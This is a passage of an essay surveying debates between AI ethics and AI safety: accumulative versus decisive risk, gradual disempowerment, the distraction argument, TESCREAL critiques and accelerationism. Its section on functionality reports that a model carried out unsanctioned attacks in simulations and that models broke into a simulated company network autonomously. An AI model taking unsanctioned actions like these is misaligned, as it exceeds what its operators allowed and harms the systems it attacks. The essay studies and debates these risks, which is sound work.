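Early in her paper, Kasirzadeh says that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could set off the collapse. But the attack in her MISTER scenario blacks out three continents at once. Such an abrupt, large-scale event puts the scenario uncomfortably close to a decisive one, although no superintelligence is behind it. The earlier harms help explain the collapse only if a healthy society would have survived the same attack. In the calculation above, a shock of 60 brings down only the weakened society, but a shock of 110 would bring down either. Kasirzadeh presumably has the smaller kind in mind, since she blames distrust and economic fragility for the failure to recover. A regional blackout that a healthy society would have fixed in a week would have made her point better.

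She also gives no probability. She says there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and wants researchers to give "equal attention" to the ways social harms compound. But having no reason to rank one below the other is not evidence that they are equally likely. For MISTER to happen, several trends must worsen for years, repairs must fail, a huge attack must succeed, and the collapse must be permanent. Each condition makes that exact scenario less likely. Many other scenarios would fit the hypothesis, though, and detailed scenarios of AI takeover have the same problem.

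Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions combine. She replies that the complexity is an advantage, because it reflects how AI interacts with society, and that it calls for better monitoring and computer simulations. That is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a realistic account of a complex system may still be useless for prediction. She leaves it to later work to measure the risk and locate the critical thresholds.

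Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers of governance. The first is central oversight to guard against a superintelligence, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. The second is a network of bodies to guard against accumulating harms. Each would watch one sector and share what it finds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The network would be useful even if civilisation was never in danger, because somebody should be tracking AI-driven fraud and power failures anyway. But it could not reliably give warning before a critical threshold was crossed, because nobody knows how to locate that threshold.

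### Vredenburgh on survival stories

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to criticise another model of AI risk, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne set out in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways to survive, any one of which is enough. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, humanity could ban the research, the systems' own goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

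Vredenburgh objects that scientific barriers protect only against dangers that require extremely powerful AI. If ordinary systems spread through banks, governments and armies without suitable safeguards, society could become fragile enough to collapse. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne could answer that they were asking only about extremely powerful AI. But they also use their four stories to estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity, and that estimate will be too low if accumulative collapse is possible.

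Vredenburgh uses a financial crisis as a model for accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so no banks failed and nothing prompted stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that one shock could bring down the whole system. This is better evidence for Kasirzadeh than COVID-19 because it shows a system becoming less resilient without anyone noticing. It also shows that close connections can protect a system for years before they spread the damage from a shock.

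Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees for decisive risks, but in a system like the banks in her example, the warning accident may not come until it is too late. She suggests developing something like the stress tests that central banks use to see how well banks would withstand a sudden shock. Those tests became important after the 2008 crisis, so her example also supports Jedlička's point that societies learn from shocks.

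Measuring the fragility might not be enough to make governments act. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. But each new use of AI adds only a tiny risk and often a real benefit, so a government applying the principle case by case will allow every one. If it considers all the uses together, the same principle may call for caution. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, finds nothing in the principle that settles which way to apply it.

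### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route to existential catastrophe, with no trigger and perhaps no visible decline. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Pay for human work has made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and states that keep people in charge will lose to competitors that don't.

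Governments funded by AI profits could then become like oil states, which have less need to listen to their citizens. The economy might keep growing, and people could stay rich while losing all influence over it, or AI companies could eventually outbid them for land and energy. State benefits would reduce the hardship, but would also make people depend on a government that no longer needed them.

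Kulveit and colleagues better explain why the damage would be permanent, because in their account people lose the means of recovery. The survivors in Kasirzadeh's scenario might rebuild a power grid, but people have little left to bargain with once nobody needs their labour, taxes or military service. However, Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will outcompete people in almost every role, whereas Kasirzadeh assumes only that AI will be widespread and badly managed. Their account is therefore harder to accept for a reader who doubts that AI will become so capable. Jedlička also objects that they play down the chance of revolt by assuming that AI-run security forces would suppress it, and argues that countries with different institutions won't all go the same way.

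### What the argument offers AI ethics

Kasirzadeh intends her hypothesis to connect AI ethics and AI safety. She cites Hinton's dismissive comparison of Gebru's concerns with his own as an example of the habit of treating social and existential risks from AI as unrelated. If social harms can build up into catastrophe, ethics and safety researchers may be studying different parts of the same causal chain, and can share methods. For example, she thinks interpretability work first done to address social risks has helped research on existential risks.

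The argument is most useful for persuading people who already worry about extinction. It gives them a reason to fund research on disinformation or unemployment, but no reason to care about harms that could not lead to collapse, and Kasirzadeh accepts that some social harms could not. Porcha Woodruff's arrest on a false facial recognition match was wrong whether or not it made society more fragile. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that adopts the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks, has headings under accumulative risk for epistemic erosion, concentration of power, mass unemployment, value lock-in and enfeeblement, but not for discrimination.

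Even the harms that do qualify may seem to matter only as steps towards extinction. Kasirzadeh never says this, and a harm can be bad both in itself and for what it leads to. But a funder who ranked projects by how much they help prevent collapse would nearly always choose one on power grids over one on welfare claimants.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, avoid this problem by keeping the idea that harms accumulate without requiring them to end in existential catastrophe. They imagine a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and harmless on its own, but over many conversations the person may find it harder to consider any other explanation. A test that checks one answer at a time would miss this. Ethics and safety researchers could study such patterns together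 without agreeing on how likely civilisation is to collapse.

Evidence for even this modest kind of accumulation is still thin. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

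## Why some researchers reject one field, both fields or the attempt to join them

Anyone who wants to join AI ethics and AI safety assumes that both are worth having, which some critics deny. The most common objection to AI safety, the distraction argument, is that the field draws resources away from present harms.

### The distraction argument

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises its two complaints: talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to build AI, and it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad added that companies use such talk to look responsible while deflecting pressure over the harm they cause now.

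Bristow and colleagues describe how AI companies gain when anyone discusses existential risk. Such discussion makes their products sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits, and it lets them call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on copyright or surveillance. Even a sincere academic safety researcher with no ties to a company can help it in this way without meaning to.

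Swoboda and colleagues rewrote the argument as explicit premises. Critics blame talk of existential risk for more hype and investment, for the dominance of executives who want to regulate themselves, for companies' focus on the future, and for politicians' focus on laws about future systems. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that the talk causes any of these. The success of ChatGPT, for example, could explain both the rise in investment and the rise in worry. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.)

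They are probably right about causes, but a critic could accept that executives were already powerful in 2023 and still complain that existential risk gave those executives a better excuse.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the argument on the public between February and June 2024. Most of the 10,800 participants were in the United States, and the rest were in Britain. Some read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

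The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms, by 0.18 points. The result most favorable to the distraction argument came from the second study, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and the third and largest study found no such drop.

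This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least not straight away. But people can rate every risk as more worrying at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which to fund. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, which would be closer to political attention, but their article's main results cover only the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as human, likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

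The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, thinks the perceived conflict centres on the idea that the fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and money. The pool may not be fixed, since alarm about one danger can draw money to the whole subject. Häggström reports that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially during 2023, after the open letters on existential risk. However, ChatGPT had appeared only months earlier and raised interest in AI generally, so nobody knows how much AI ethics would have grown without the alarm about existential risk. If its funding grew by half but would otherwise have doubled, that alarm was still a distraction. The British government's spending on its Foundation Model Taskforce fits the distraction argument, but doesn't show that AI ethics would have received the money instead.

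Critics who call existential risk a "distraction" also assume that it deserves less attention than it gets. Meredith Whittaker has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, any money spent on it is wasted, but if the risk is real, moving some money towards it could be justified even if AI ethics lost funding. So these critics still have to argue about the risk itself, and Häggström complains that they rarely do.

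### Gebru and Torres on the origins of AI safety

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas that AI safety grew out of. In a 2024 paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, they trace much of the thinking behind the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. AGI is roughly a system that matches people across most mental tasks. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are overlapping movements concerned with technology and the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. They say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that the builders talk of "safety" to escape accountability.

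Gebru and Torres offer an explanation for why people who say AI might kill everyone are building it. Häggström rejects most of what they say but concedes that they have some evidence on this point. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction and kept racing ahead. He adds that until about 2022, safety researchers treated proposals to slow AI down as nearly taboo. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* goes further and claims that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

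Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that the label is useful for spotting shared assumptions but misleading as a description of people's beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay kills people whom AI could have saved. Both think AI will largely determine the future, but that doesn't give them a common programme, just as believing in elections doesn't give Republicans and Democrats one. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), itself a critical study of the assumptions behind AGI, also warns that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Häggström points out that when Gebru and Torres quoted Hinton's comparison of AI takeover with discrimination, they cut the clause in which he said that discrimination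 needs to be confronted urgently.

Even an accurate history would not settle whether AI is dangerous, though it could reasonably make an outsider trust safety researchers less. If people believe in AI takeover because their friends do, the number of believers is poor evidence that it will happen. But anyone can check an argument or a test result without trusting the person who produced it. Gebru and Torres also urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly. Someone who thinks AGI should never be built could support this safety proposal.

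### Whether the systems work well enough to fear

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) based their criticism on how AI products performed. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transport authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Raji and colleagues sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 by type, from attempts at tasks no software could do to cases where makers overstated what their products could do. Given these failures, they called fears of losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature".

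Raji and colleagues' doubt that AI systems work at all is out of date for the most capable models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company would therefore be harder to attack, and breaking into a company falls far short of taking over the world.

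They also wrote that fears about badly chosen goals presume an industry that can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective. This part of their argument now supports the safety researchers' case, because many of these researchers worry about a highly capable system that doesn't stick to what people asked for. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

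The rest of the paper is less dated, because a better model from OpenAI doesn't improve a benefits agency's fraud detector. Raji and colleagues also criticised fairness research for assuming that products work. Auditors of hiring tools often check that a protected group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's, a test that a tool picking candidates at random would normally pass. They rarely check that the tool identifies good employees.

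### Objections to AI ethics

Safety researchers seldom publish attacks on AI ethics, and tend to express their doubts about it in interviews and online remarks. Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. Similarly, most of the confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted were from ethics venues.

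Some of these researchers make the scoping argument, which holds that engineers need a problem with clear limits and a test for success, such as "don't reveal users' addresses". "Don't reinforce structural injustice" is too broad to meet that standard, and a software team can't repair a labour market. Even a more precise demand for fairness can turn out to combine several demands that can't all be met.

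Suppose a bank's tool assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would default, and in group B, 20 would. In both groups the tool flags 80% of the people who would default and 20% of those who would repay, so it is fair in the sense that its error rates are equal. It flags 50 people in group A, of whom 40 would default, and 32 people in group B, of whom 16 would. A flag is therefore right 80% of the time in group A but 50% of the time in group B. As long as the groups default at different rates and the tool wrongly flags some people, the error rates and the reliability of the flags can't both be equal across the groups, so an engineer told only to "be fair" still has to choose between them.

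The example shows why vague calls for justice frustrate engineers, but also why engineers need AI ethics. The bank will end up with one kind of fairness or the other even if nobody thinks about it, and once somebody has chosen, the engineering is straightforward. AI safety has the same difficulty. Bristow and colleagues point out that "alignment", the aim of making AI do what people want, leaves open whose wishes count, how to combine them, and whether to follow what people say they want or what is good for them. They also find it odd that ethics researchers expect developers to do something about social problems, which are very hard to solve, while safety researchers doubt that developers can solve technical problems that are their own job.

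Some also doubt the value of AI ethics because they consider the harms it studies less serious. Bristow and colleagues report a comparison of this work to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. This view doesn't have to depend on the interests of people who haven't been born. Häggström still accepts the longtermist case, but now prefers to say simply that AI might kill everyone alive, possibly within years. He thinks ethics researchers would find this easier to take seriously.

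The comparison is fair if the ship is sinking. But even donors who accept it need not spend everything on the larger danger. Brennan compares them to apple pickers, who do better to take the easy fruit from many trees than to strip the biggest tree bare. Large effective altruist funders spread their money in roughly this way. And some work on present harms doesn't compete for donors' money. Michigan wrongly accused Brian Russell of fraud, and the risk of AI takeover, however high, didn't justify delaying the correction it owed him.

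### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who criticised the pause letter in 2023, are sometimes described as rejecting both camps. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that people and organisations will mostly keep control of AI, and that controlling it will become a growing part of people's jobs. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them contrasting their prediction with "both utopian and dystopian visions of the future of AI".

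They mainly criticise the idea of superintelligence, which matters far more to AI safety than to AI ethics. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, they oppose aggressive safety laws such as the bill that Newsom vetoed, but not laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. They are therefore closer to rejecting one field than both. Brian Chen also objected mainly to AI safety, because he feared that "safety" would become the language of all AI policy.

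Their policy argument is that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be normal, whereas resilience is useful either way. Kasirzadeh could agree about resilience. But preparing only to recover is also risky, because if AI is not normal, society may face something it can't recover from.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer that AI is like earlier technologies from their claim that its effects will arrive gradually. Those effects may be gradual only at first. Recent tests give this objection some force, since they show AI improving faster than electricity did. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended practice network, and by December two models had beaten its hardest one. Still, models can improve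 quickly while hospitals and governments are slow to change how they use them.

Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or gullible, so ordinary work on those failings makes special research on superintelligence unnecessary. They reply that the argument is trivial if every possible mistake counts as human frailty, and that if only some mistakes count, somebody has to study takeover scenarios to find out which ones do.

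### Accelerationists

Accelerationists oppose restraining AI on either ethical or safety grounds. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, a 2025 editorial in *Science*, describes them as regarding unrestricted progress in AI as the solution to humanity's problems and stagnation as a greater danger than uncontrolled development. Their best argument is that delay also harms people. If AI would speed up the discovery of a cancer drug, people whom the drug could have saved will die while regulators deliberate, and nobody will be able to identify them.

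Whether this defeats the case for a pause depends on how many lives the delay would lose and how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year. A six-month pause that delayed all of that benefit would lead to 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one in 16,000 would save the same number on average. Anyone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by more than that should accept the delay, even without counting future generations. Accelerationists have to argue that a pause would reduce the risk by less, or that the benefits of speed are far larger.

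The argument is weaker against AI ethics, because checking a fraud detector before it cuts off someone's benefits does not delay a cancer drug. The editorial's alternative, "public interest AI", also allows for technological progress but is meant to make it fairer and more accountable to voters.

### Doubts about bridging

Häggström thinks that the conflict between ethics and safety rests "mostly on misunderstandings" and that the two fields should unite against the accelerationists. He considers each way that two of the three groups could side against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, argued on the same side as the accelerationist Yann LeCun because both doubted that AI threatens human existence. Torres pairs safety researchers with accelerationists, arguing that both want superintelligence eventually and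 would join forces once alignment seemed solved. Häggström's own pairing makes the most sense for policy, since ethics and safety researchers both want companies to answer for risks that accelerationists play down.

But the two fields can share an opponent and still have a real disagreement. Häggström says that a core issue is whether existential risk from AI is real, and he thinks many ethics researchers are badly wrong about it. He admits that he is speculating when he suggests that those who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. This explanation is unlikely to win them over. It is the same kind of argument that he dislikes in Gebru and Torres, because it explains an opponent's belief by their ideology and doesn't show that the belief is false.

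Bristow and colleagues doubt that there are two sides to bridge. Security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in poorer countries all have views on AI that fit neither the ethics nor the safety stereotype, and people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously. A grand reconciliation between ethics and safety could leave these groups out. It could also deepen the division, because people who constantly hear about two camps may start to pick one. Bristow and colleagues would rather see individuals say publicly when they agree with the supposed other side.

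Some people reject bridging on principle. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge critics who deny that there is value on both sides, but don't name them because the subject is so sensitive. Refusing makes sense for anyone who accepts Gebru and Torres's account, because joint conferences would lend respectability to a movement that they think harms marginalised people. Someone who holds this view could still support the same law on audits as a safety researcher.

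A researcher can also favour separate fields without being hostile to either one. A small calculation supports Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's worry about merging them. Suppose two groups each have a 70% chance of noticing a particular danger. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 91% of the time. If they merge and share the same assumptions, the figure could fall to 70%. Separate groups can also keep their own standards of evidence, so an audit of a welfare system doesn't have to meet standards designed for experiments on language models. Bristow and colleagues suggest a similar division within governments, with different departments responsible for different concerns under one overall plan.

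The benefit in this calculation, however, comes from two groups looking for the same danger. Most ethics and safety papers never mention the other field, so the two fields mostly look for different dangers and rarely check each other's work. They could do so while keeping separate departments and conferences. For example, ethics researchers could test how safety methods affect minorities, and safety researchers could test whether fairness measures survive a deliberate attack.
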